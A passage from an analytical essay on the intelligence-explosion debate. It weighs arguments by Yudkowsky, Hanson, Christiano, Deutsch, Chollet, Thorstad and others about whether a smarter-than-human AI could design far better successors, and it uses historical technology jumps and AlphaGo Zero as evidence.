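Part of the conclusion still holds after this change. If people build AGI soon after their tools make it possible, the best researchers at that moment will be only just good enough. But the advantage of a slightly better mind becomes a head start. Suppose the ability required falls steadily from 110 to 100 over ten years and the best human is at 100. A mind at 105 could have built AGI five years earlier. That would matter a great deal, but human researchers would still build AGI, so the difference is quantitative. It would be qualitative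 only if better tools brought the next important problem within human reach extremely slowly, or never.

The condition about quick use is plausible for any known route to AGI, because companies are spending so much on the race to build it. It is less plausible if the missing piece is an idea nobody has thought of. Researchers could then be well above the required ability for decades without knowing it, and whoever finally had the idea would not need to be smarter than their predecessors.

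### Hanson: culture did it

Hanson attributed the human advantage more to shared culture and accumulated knowledge than to anything special in an individual brain. Yudkowsky sets out this objection at length. There are many more humans than chimpanzees, and humans communicate far better. Crediting more of the Moon landing to population size and writing leaves less to credit to the brain. If the crucial change was gaining the ability to pass on knowledge, it has already happened, and a better brain wouldn't bring the same gain again.

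Yudkowsky replies that culture needed better brains too. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from one brain to another would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He adds that humans may have only begun to benefit from sharing knowledge. People pass it on slowly, through speech and years of schooling, while AI systems could copy a complete skill from one to another.

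But better sharing might add much less than sharing did in the first place. Yudkowsky gives an example that counts against his own view. A thousand beings who pass on 1 per cent of their thinking might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, but it doesn't follow that a thousand who pass on everything would outdo a hundred million who pass on 1 per cent. He replies that large gains followed the printing press, which only made sharing easier, and this suggests that speech had not already brought nearly all the benefit. His reply is suggestive, although much else changed in the centuries after printing.

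Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) applies the cultural explanation to AI. Pope argues that human abilities rose sharply once people could pass on what they had learned, whereas other animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so he sees no similar loss to remove and no reason to expect a similar jump.

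*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* responds that an unusual trait of modern humans need not have caused their rise. Chihuahuas are more loyal and less dangerous than wolves, but that doesn't mean their ancestors succeeded because they started out that way. This caution is fair, and it applies equally to the claim that bigger brains caused humans' rise. Humans differ from chimpanzees in dozens of ways, and we have only one case from which to work out which differences mattered.

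Even if Hanson was right about apes and humans, his explanation doesn't settle how an AI would compare with a human scientist. Chimpanzees have no written knowledge to draw on, but the AI and the scientist would both have access to the same written knowledge. The spread of results among Olympiad contestants from the same country is therefore better evidence than the Moon landing of how much a better mind adds when access to knowledge is equal.

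Sharing knowledge could also narrow the gap between an AI and human researchers. Yudkowsky points out that hominids pulled away from chimpanzees because hominid genes couldn't spread to chimpanzees. Countries don't diverge in the same way because knowledge spreads between them. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, which he attributed to China importing knowledge produced elsewhere. If an AI's owners published its discoveries, human researchers could catch up in the same way, at least on the discoveries they could understand.

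### Christiano: nothing was selecting apes for usefulness

The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over Hanson's side of the debate in 2018 with an essay on the speed of the transition to advanced AI. He still gave about a one-in-three chance to the fast transition that Yudkowsky expected, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano replies that the comparison treats chimpanzees as a failed attempt at humans. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for science, technology or passing on culture. When a skill has had little effect on survival, simple changes may greatly improve it, and it can improve quickly once it starts to matter. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time. They would find such changes early, so usefulness should rise steadily and an AI somewhat below human level should already be valuable.

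The AI researcher Rohin Shah defended this view with an analogy in the comments on Richard Ngo's essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. In it, a student spends years on physics, then needs abstract algebra for general relativity and learns it quickly. A graph of her skill at algebra would show a sudden leap, but a graph of her skill at physics would not, because she had been working on physics all along.

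Ngo doubts that selection explains the whole leap. Culture may be of little use until a species is good at copying, and then quickly become valuable. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone makes a mistake. At 95 per cent it passes through about 20, and at 98 per cent about 50. A small improvement in copying therefore greatly increases how much a group can accumulate, even if selection favours culture throughout. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Each skill, such as catching a fish or building a house, might have its own sharp threshold, while the number of skills a species can pass on rises smoothly as copying improves.

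Ngo gave a 40 per cent probability to explanations like his own, in which culture becomes useful only once other abilities are in place, and 45 per cent to explanations like Christiano's. He gave the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that culture needs complicated mental machinery that takes a long time to evolve. He called these numbers very rough.

He also questioned whether AI developers look for every simple and powerful improvement. They might overlook one for years while computers kept getting faster, and discovering it would then produce a large jump. Shah thought this missed the point, because evolution wasn't selecting for culture or intelligence in chimpanzees, whereas developers do select for intelligence, even if badly.

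Christiano's reply is persuasive against one use of the comparison. Nobody bred chimpanzees for science, so their failure at it is poor evidence that an AI slightly below human level would be useless. But his reply is mainly about the approach to human level. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay online in 2021, the first passage they took up stated that the main disagreement is not about what happens once a superintelligent AI exists. Someone who accepts all of Christiano's reply can still expect a smarter-than-human system to be far better than human researchers, but would expect its immediate predecessors to be nearly as good.

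### Deutsch: human minds are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there are no further thresholds of this kind. He argues that human minds are universal, meaning that a person can in principle understand anything that any mind can. If he is right, a machine could surpass people only by having more speed or memory.

Yudkowsky discusses a version of this idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, where a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that minds at the human level can think about anything thinkable. He traces it to the result in computer science that a simple machine following a few basic rules can, with enough time and memory, carry out any computation that a more complicated computer can. By analogy, a mind that is general enough should need no further kind of generality.

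Yudkowsky answers that this sort of universality is too easy to achieve, since by this standard an immortal mouse would be universal too. Some people try to learn linear algebra and never manage it. If one of them were immortal and had unlimited paper, they could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, one step at a time. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person doing the simulation still wouldn't.

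Time also matters. On Yudkowsky's crude estimate, a brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone who worked through one operation a second would need more than 300 million years to simulate one second of thought. If two minds can both understand everything, but one needs an afternoon and the other needs longer than its species will exist, the difference is qualitative by any test with a realistic time limit. So even if Deutsch is right that minds would differ only in speed and memory, those differences could be an enormous advantage.

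Deutsch's supporters could reasonably reply that people who fail at linear algebra lack good teaching, time or interest, and that the right explanation would let them learn it without simulating von Neumann. That may be true of linear algebra, but it is harder to know whether it's true of ideas that nobody has had yet. Yudkowsky concedes that every future technology people can now imagine seems to be within human understanding, but this is weak evidence, since people could hardly imagine a technology they couldn't understand.

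Yudkowsky's general answer to these replies is that humans may well have crossed important thresholds, but are unlikely to have crossed the last one. People can't add more brain when a problem needs it, rewrite the way they think, or follow a billion steps of reasoning without a mistake. A machine could have these abilities, but that doesn't show that any one of them would change research as much as language did. He also admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about thresholds crossed only once.

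### Thresholds and language models

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, restate the case with fewer assumptions about evolution. They argue that hominid brains gradually got slightly bigger and slightly better, but the results were abrupt. They compare this to nuclear fission, where a reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more, but grows by itself if the average is slightly above one. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

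They think AI probably has thresholds too, but they don't claim to know where. Better long-term memory might be one, or the ability to keep learning after training. Another might be the ability to build better AI systems. They also accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI as they were for humans, because AI systems have known something of both from the start.

The language models developers have built since 2013, which learn mainly from human writing, have improved fairly smoothly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that its results have roughly followed an exponential curve for several years. They point out that slow, smooth growth in the uranium pile would not have guaranteed safety. But the size of the pile is an input, whereas METR measures results. If small improvements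 had produced an abrupt leap like the one from apes to humans, it should have shown up in those results. Their smoothness is good evidence that language models have not yet crossed a threshold of that size, but much weaker evidence about whether one lies ahead.

The models' growth in size supports the same conclusion. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. GPT-4, released four years later, had about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is more than a thousandfold increase, or roughly five successive quadruplings. The models became much more useful, but no single quadrupling is known to have produced anything like the difference between apes and humans. Parameters are not neurons, and Yudkowsky never thought that size alone explained the gap, so this is mainly evidence against the simplest version of the comparison,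 in which a brain three or four times larger accounts for the entire difference.

Language models are also a problem for any timetable drawn from evolution. In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined that engineers might take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*. He wrote that he would be astonished if reaching human level then took another 90, given how much of the brain humans share with other apes. If it did, he would conclude that the engineers had reached the level of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one. Language models fit that description well. They could write fluent essays before they could reliably do simple things that any ape can do, so the order in which hominids gained their abilities is a poor guide to the order in which AI will gain them.

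Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, also argues for a threshold, but for a different kind of AI. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has and language models lack. As evidence, he points out that little evolution separates chimpanzees from humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and computers, all with one unchanged brain design. Most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to run a single learning algorithm. Once researchers find that algorithm, he expects them to need zero to 30 person-years of further work to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one far beyond humans.

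Byrnes argues that language models are different because nearly all their power comes from imitating human text, which gets them to a high level quickly but gives them no obvious way to go beyond existing human knowledge. A system that had to work everything out for itself would take a long time to reach human level, but there would be no reason for its progress to stop there. Developers now also train language models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. Because this isn't imitation, it might take the models beyond human knowledge, but Byrnes expects it won't be enough.

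Christiano would expect developers to add each advantage gradually and well before human level. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck, something that holds the new kind of AI back for years but still lets it do impressive work in the meantime, and he can't think of one. His reply raises a useful question for people who expect gradual progress, but his failure to think of a bottleneck is limited evidence, because nobody has built the system and engineers often discover what slows a technology down only by trying to make it work.

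Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky puts too much emphasis on whether AI would be far better than humans at AI research. He thinks that whatever made a system that good at AI research would make it equally good at everything else. In his view, the decisive step would come earlier, with the discovery of the core algorithm, which he expects humans to make.

Steady progress in language models can't refute this view, because Byrnes predicts only that they will fall short. By this he means that he expects them never to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, as groups of humans can do without help from any other kind of mind. If language models did this, he would be wrong about them, but a different and more powerful kind of AI might still be undiscovered.

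## 2017 to 2024: the argument that no mind has ever designed a smarter one

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, who wrote the widely used machine-learning library Keras, argued that no mind has ever designed a smarter one, and that this is not a coincidence. The evolution of apes into humans is not a counterexample, because evolution didn't design anything.

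### Chollet's argument

Chollet argues against the idea that an AI only slightly better than humans at general problem-solving could start an intelligence explosion. He objects that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He infers that one person can't do it in one lifetime, because otherwise "over billions of trials, it would have already occurred" (reprinted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*, 2018).

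Chollet thinks civilisation may eventually build a superhuman AI, because billions of people accumulate knowledge over thousands of years and keep most of it outside their brains, in books, computers and mathematics. But he thinks a superhuman AI could develop an AI greater than itself "no more than any of us can", a line Yudkowsky quotes in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In his view, the AI would be one more contributor, and civilisation would go on improving AI at roughly the pace it always has.

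His observation about human brains is almost certainly true, if having clever children doesn't count as designing them. His explanation is plausible too, since every existing AI system depends on the work of thousands of people. The inference from people to AI is much weaker, because it assumes that a smarter-than-human AI would matter to civilisation about as much as one person does, which his opponents deny.

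### Exceptional people

Chollet supports the inference by arguing that if the brain mattered most, people with extreme IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable. He sees no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact than someone with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. Chollet estimates that 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more, and asks how many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as significant as Watson's.

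But far more people have IQs around 130. About 2 per cent score 130 or higher, which was roughly 150 million people when Chollet wrote. If each of the 50,000 were a hundred times as likely as the others to make a great discovery, the larger group would still make about thirty times as many. Most great scientists would therefore come from the larger group even if IQ mattered enormously. The long-term studies of mathematically gifted children avoid this problem by comparing rates of achievement instead of naming famous people, and they found that differences within the top 1 per cent predict later achievement.

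The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in his 2021 essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes the essay as an examination of the idea that programs could endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang points out that people with very high IQs can't raise other people's IQs. Making an average person brilliant looks easier than making a brilliant person more brilliant, but nobody knows how to do either.

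This is better evidence than Chollet's count of brains. Few people have ever tried to design a mind, but parents and teachers have tried to make children cleverer for thousands of years. Still, their main obstacle may be the brain itself, as in Chalmers's contrast between biological reproduction and machine learning. Every day, AI developers copy a system, change a million of its connections, test the result and go back to the earlier version if the change was a mistake, which nobody can do with a child's brain. They have made their systems more capable many times, and nobody thinks they had to be cleverer than the best teachers to do it.

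This difference answers Chiang, but it doesn't support the claim that a smarter designer would do far better. If software is easy to improve because anyone can edit and test it, ordinary researchers benefit too.

### Chimpanzees and the human range

Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line. His main reply is that the same reasoning would imply that humans can't do much more than chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but humans have walked on the Moon. Anyone who thinks a superhuman mind couldn't do much more than people can has to explain why the argument fails for chimpanzees and humans but works for humans and AI.

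Chollet could answer that culture made the difference, since he writes that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". That raises the dispute over culture and brains again, and it is no easier to settle here. But the chimpanzee reply doesn't depend on it, because apes that lived several million years ago were a poor guide to what their descendants would do, whatever the cause.

The rule that a somewhat different mind will fail where existing ones failed still works well for most pairs of related species. A gorilla can't do much engineering that a chimpanzee can't, and someone who predicted this from watching chimpanzees would have been right. But the rule was badly wrong once, and neither its usual success nor that one exception can show whether a smarter-than-human AI would succeed.

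Yudkowsky's other main reply is that differences among humans don't show the limits of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and it could not have contained a complex new mechanism that everyone else lacked. If such a mechanism needed ten separately inherited parts and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too few for selection to favour the parts for what they do together. Complex mechanisms therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and individuals differ mostly in small adjustments to them. Yudkowsky compares humans to cars of the same model, with the same engine in slightly different sizes.

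That is a strong reply when the AI has a brain a hundred times the size of von Neumann's and thinks a million times faster. It is much weaker for an AI only slightly better than the best human, which might differ from von Neumann about as much as he differed from his most talented colleagues. If so, the human range is quite a good guide to what the AI could do, because predicting just beyond the data is safer than predicting far beyond it. The reply would be strong again if the AI had a very different design and scored only slightly above humans overall because it was far better at some things and worse at others.

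### Whether one mind can be more general than another

Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He argues that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. If he is right, calling a mind simply smarter than ours makes little sense.

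Yudkowsky replies with three ways to predict the tosses of a possibly unfair coin. One predictor always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads from the tosses so far. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the estimate is

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 5/6. If the true chance is 73 per cent, the rule is nearly as good as the fixed guess after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. The third predictor, a human, can do everything the rule does and also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails.

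Each of these predictors is more general than the one before. They perform equally well only if every possible sequence is equally likely, in which case a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. A commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, similarly argued that superintelligent machines would have to outperform humans in this universe, so it doesn't matter that they would be as helpless as humans in a completely random one.

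The theorem therefore doesn't rule out smarter minds, and Chollet's later work gives a way to compare them. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that in 2019 Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. He suggested measuring this with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. With this definition, someone could test whether a system had designed a more intelligent one. The definition doesn't establish whether a system that learns efficiently would also be good at design.

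### One mind and a whole civilisation

Chollet's claim that only civilisations build minds is harder to answer. Yudkowsky replies that it assumes no single agent can get much further on any problem than human civilisation has. He thinks this is plainly false because machines have surpassed all of humanity's accumulated skill at chess and Go, and Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of chess players working together. Chollet would have to explain why building AI is different. One possible difference is that chess needs no laboratories, suppliers or costly experiments.

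Chollet could be right that a system couldn't design its successor alone, even if that system were far better at the job than any human researcher. Suppose it takes ten million years of human work to build an AI better than the current best. A researcher with a 40-year career would contribute one part in 250,000. A system that does the work of a hundred researchers would still need 100,000 years to finish without help. The four-step argument only requires the system to be far better than people at the work, and it can use the same libraries, computers and colleagues as they do.

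It is unclear whether an AI system should count as one individual, since its owners could run thousands of copies. Yudkowsky thinks it makes little difference whether we describe the copies as one agent or a hundred, so long as they act coherently. If a group of copies counts as one mind, the failures of individual humans are the wrong comparison, and a research institute or a whole field would be a closer one.

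The broadest form of the argument from no precedent says that even humanity working together has never designed a smarter mind. That would no longer be true once someone had built a smarter-than-human AI, unless the system came from something other than human design, and the question of what such an AI could do arises in practice only after one exists. However, one success would not tell us how hard the next would be.

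### How much the missing precedent changes the odds

The usual way to weigh evidence between two views is to ask how likely the evidence would be if each were true. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio of these two probabilities gives the new odds.

No human working alone has designed a mind smarter than their own, but this is very weak evidence against the view that a mind somewhat smarter than the best human could design a better one. The failure is certain if that view is wrong, and almost certain, say 99.9 per cent likely, if it is right, because on that view the task needs a mind smarter than any human. Someone who began by giving the two possibilities equal odds should therefore lower the probability of the optimistic one by a fortieth of a percentage point. Yudkowsky makes much the same argument without the numbers. He says that von Neumann would have been no more impressive than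 he was even in a world where an AI with a far larger and faster brain could accomplish enormous things.

The same evidence counts heavily against a different claim, that one AI, no better than a good researcher and working at human speed, could redesign itself into something far smarter. Suppose 10,000 able people had tried, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The probability that all of them would fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance, all of them would fail about 37 per cent of the time, so the evidence is still consistent with a very small chance per person.

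Chollet's supporters can strengthen their case by pointing to the absence of partial successes. If the ability to design minds rises smoothly with intelligence, the most brilliant people should have come close. One of them might, for example, have single-handedly written a program that improved itself for several rounds before it stalled. Suppose the chance of seeing something like this by now was 20 per cent if the optimistic view is right, and zero if the rival view is right. Its absence then multiplies the odds of the optimistic view by 0.8. Someone who thought the two views equally likely would lower their confidence in the optimistic view from 50 per cent to about 44, and someone who started at 90 per cent would go to about 88.

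These changes are real but small. They would be much larger if the optimistic view had strongly predicted partial success. If it had given partial success a 90 per cent chance, the factor would be 0.1, and a person who started at 50 per cent should drop to about 9 per cent. The size of the change therefore depends mainly on how close to success a smooth rise in ability would have brought the best humans. Nobody has worked that out, and the 20 per cent is only an illustration.

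Whether there has been partial success is also debatable. Individual researchers have devised methods that made AI systems much better, though all of them relied on other people's tools to build the result. If that counts as partial success, and if it was 20 per cent likely under the optimistic view and 10 per cent likely under the rival view, the odds of the optimistic view should double. Deciding what counts as partial success before looking at the history would help prevent the same events from being used to support either side.

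### Laplace's rule and the billions of trials

Chollet's "billions of trials" sound much more decisive than a factor of 0.8 because Laplace's rule, applied to ten billion trials with no successes, gives the next trial a chance of about one in ten billion.

The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, like repeated tosses of one coin. That might be reasonable for the next human baby, but it isn't for a new kind of mind. If ten billion sparrows have failed to lift a brick, the next sparrow will almost certainly fail too, but we learn little about whether an eagle could lift it. That depends on whether the eagle resembles a sparrow in the ways that matter for lifting bricks, which we can't find out by testing more sparrows.

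The billions of trials in the record can have almost no effect on the estimate. Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident that a smarter-than-human AI is like a human in whatever determines success. If it is, its chance of success is one in ten billion. If it isn't, the record is irrelevant, and Laplace's rule with no trials gives it a chance of one half. The overall chance is then almost exactly 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. Using a thousand trials instead of ten billion changes this by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With 99 per cent confidence in the resemblance, the chance falls to about half a per cent. The estimate depends almost entirely on how likely the AI is to resemble a human in those respects, which the two sides were already arguing about. The one half is only what the rule gives when there are no data, so it isn't evidence that the AI would succeed.

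The count of trials is also far too high. Most people who have ever lived had no computer, had never heard of AI and never tried to build a smarter mind, so they did not fail at it. Billions of people had lived and died without building an aeroplane by 1900, three years before the Wright brothers flew one. Only a tiny minority of people have seriously tried to build a smarter mind, nearly all of them in the past 75 years. Many are still working, so it is too early to count their attempts as failures.

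### Nothing measures the rise above human level

The same test applies equally to Chollet's opponents. If the absence of a precedent was nearly certain on both views, it isn't evidence for either. His opponents can explain it by saying that the threshold lies just above the best human, which makes their claim consistent with the evidence but isn't a reason to believe it.

On a scale of ability where the best human is at 100, three different curves for research output could all fit everything we know about people and still differ at 105. On one curve, a system at 105 would get 5 per cent more done than the best human, on another twice as much, and on the third a thousand times as much. Data from below 100 can make some of these curves seem more natural than others. The Olympiad results, for example, make it reasonable to expect some steepness to continue. But nobody has observed a mind at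 105, so we can't tell which curve is right, and the four-step argument works only if it is one of the steeper ones.

This is why both sides argue so much about what to expect in advance. One approach is to ask how often other technologies have suddenly leapt ahead, and another is to decide which side has to produce the evidence.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity had been rising by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from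 the earlier trend.

They examined 38 trends and found that 32 per cent contained at least one large, robust jump. On average, each trend had 0.001 of these jumps a year, or about a 1 per cent chance per decade. They had picked technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so both figures are probably too high for technology in general. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate list of candidate technologies, checked eight that the group had also investigated. Three contained a large, robust jump, close to the original 32 per cent.

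The ten events behind these jumps include the first nuclear weapons. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace concluded that such jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends.

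Her account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how a threshold can turn steady improvement into a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but it couldn't stay in the air for the roughly 1,600 miles across. Aeroplanes got faster every year without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. When one had the range, in 1919, it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI research ability might jump in a similar way, because a system could get steadily better at most parts of the work while one missing skill stopped it from finishing anything important.

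Such a jump need not be a surprise. Grace notes that someone who tracked the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the leap that intercontinental missiles made in 1957. The equivalent for AI would be to identify the missing skill and measure how quickly systems were acquiring it.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an earlier review, gives a reason to expect fewer jumps in the things people care about most. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed would jump but value for money would not. Similarly, nuclear weapons were a huge leap in explosive power but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. This reasoning applies only if people know roughly where the threshold is and can reach it by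 spending more, so an unexpected idea could still cause a jump.

These figures show that sudden leaps have happened before. They are less useful for estimating what a smarter-than-human researcher could do, because the size of a jump in years depends on how fast the trend was already rising. If the output of AI research doubled every year, a system that suddenly increased it tenfold would put it only 3.3 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts requires at least ten years for even a moderate jump, and a thousandfold increase would fall just short of that. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump worth ten years, but a system could be far better than human researchers without causing one.

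### The burden of proof

Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have to produce evidence for it and have not done so. He defines their hypothesis as sustained, accelerating growth in the intelligence of AI systems until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He says such a claim starts with a low probability, so it needs strong evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations.

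Someone who gives the hypothesis a 1 per cent chance needs evidence that multiplies its odds by 99 to reach 50 per cent. Three independent considerations that each double the odds multiply them by eight, raising the probability to only about 7.5 per cent. Someone who starts at 30 per cent and accepts the same three considerations ends up at about 77 per cent. The burden of proof is therefore a judgement about the starting probability, and people who disagree about that can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence.

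One of Thorstad's reasons for starting low is that new ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies spent so much more on research. He argues that the decline comes from the problems, not the researchers, so AIs doing research would face it too.

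At that rate of decline, a tenfold increase in research ability would offset about 34 years of falling productivity. That benefit is large but finite, and faster researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner. This pattern fits Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace. He thinks physics progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous 50 years. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades but blames bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to slow a single unified AI. The slowdown would carry over to AI researchers if Thorstad is right, but not if Yudkowsky is right about the cause.

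Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If only nine-tenths of a process can be sped up, the whole can go at most ten times as fast. Chollet makes a similar claim when he says that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design, which Yudkowsky finds startling. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose minds run a thousand times faster but who can't do new physics or biology experiments, and he guesses that they might make progress 50 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, that would be possible only if no more than about 2 per cent of the work couldn't be sped up. His guess allows for researchers switching to smaller and quicker experiments, which the formula leaves out. Still, the disagreement between a tenfold and a fiftyfold gain depends on whether faster thinking can shorten 90 or 98 per cent of the work, which neither side has measured.

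Thorstad also argues that rapid growth runs into physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the energy a chip can take without overheating, and that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. In games, weather forecasting and predicting protein shapes, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains on the usual measures. How much that matters depends on the measure. Each time a player's chess rating rises by a fixed number of points, the odds of beating a given opponent are multiplied by the same factor, so linear growth in the rating means exponential growth in those odds.

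Thorstad objects that Chalmers can't support a claim about sustained growth with a single example. Alan Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had found the easy improvements. Even if a small lead in ability produced a large lead in results then, we can infer little from that about the hundredth round of improvement. This is a good objection to a long series of gains, but it matters less for the next gain. Thorstad himself allows that falling productivity may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Someone can therefore accept his whole case against an intelligence explosion and still think that the first smarter-than-human system will be far better than people at building the second.

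### The argument restated in 2025

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, also argues from the lack of precedent, but he uses the sixty years of AI research since Good proposed the intelligence explosion, a more relevant set of cases than every human who ever lived. He finds "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in that time. He adds that attempts at self-improving AI have levelled off after one or two rounds, and that humans thought of every major new design between 2023 and 2025. He argues that the absence of an explosion for so long should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

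His evidence is better than Chollet's because the cases involve people who were trying to improve AI. But Good predicted an explosion only after someone had built a machine far better than humans at everything, and nobody had done that by November 2025. So the lack of an explosion by then is just as likely if Good was right as if he was wrong. The levelling off is more informative because it concerns systems that exist, but it is mainly evidence against the idea that AI well below human level could improve itself without end.

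El Louadi also argues that the returns to AI research are shrinking. Annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no system can score above 100 per cent, so yearly gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, however quickly the systems are improving. His claim that no model had ever proposed and tested a new design of its own is easier to check, and developers have since given AI systems a growing share of AI research.

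## 2017 to 2026: what machines that passed the best humans at games and mathematics show

Machines have already passed the best humans at several individual tasks, and people have measured their progress both before and after that point. These machines are only partial precedents, since a program that plays Go can't do research. But their records can show whether human ability is near a natural limit, and whether results jump once a machine passes the best humans.

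### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had started by learning to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position and estimates who will win. A search then explores 1,600 continuations, mostly ones the network rates highly, and produces better probabilities. The program plays both sides of a game this way, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities are closer to those the search produced. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

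The quantity that training reduces is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *v* is the predicted result and *z* the real one, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the player to move wins, the first term is 1 when the network predicted an even position (*v* = 0) and 0.04 when it predicted 0.8. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, *p*, match the search's, *π*. The last term penalizes extreme values of the network's parameters, *θ*.

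AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, about 19 a second. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Human knowledge of Go therefore did not limit how well a program could play, at least if the program didn't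 depend on that knowledge.

This partly answers the argument from no precedent. Each version of the network helped to train a stronger one, round after round, without human help. But the program never improved the learning method itself, which stayed exactly as people had written it. People also made the design improvements. Switching to a newer type of network added over 600 points to the program's rating, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

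### What a rating gap means

Those points are on the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use to compare strength. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

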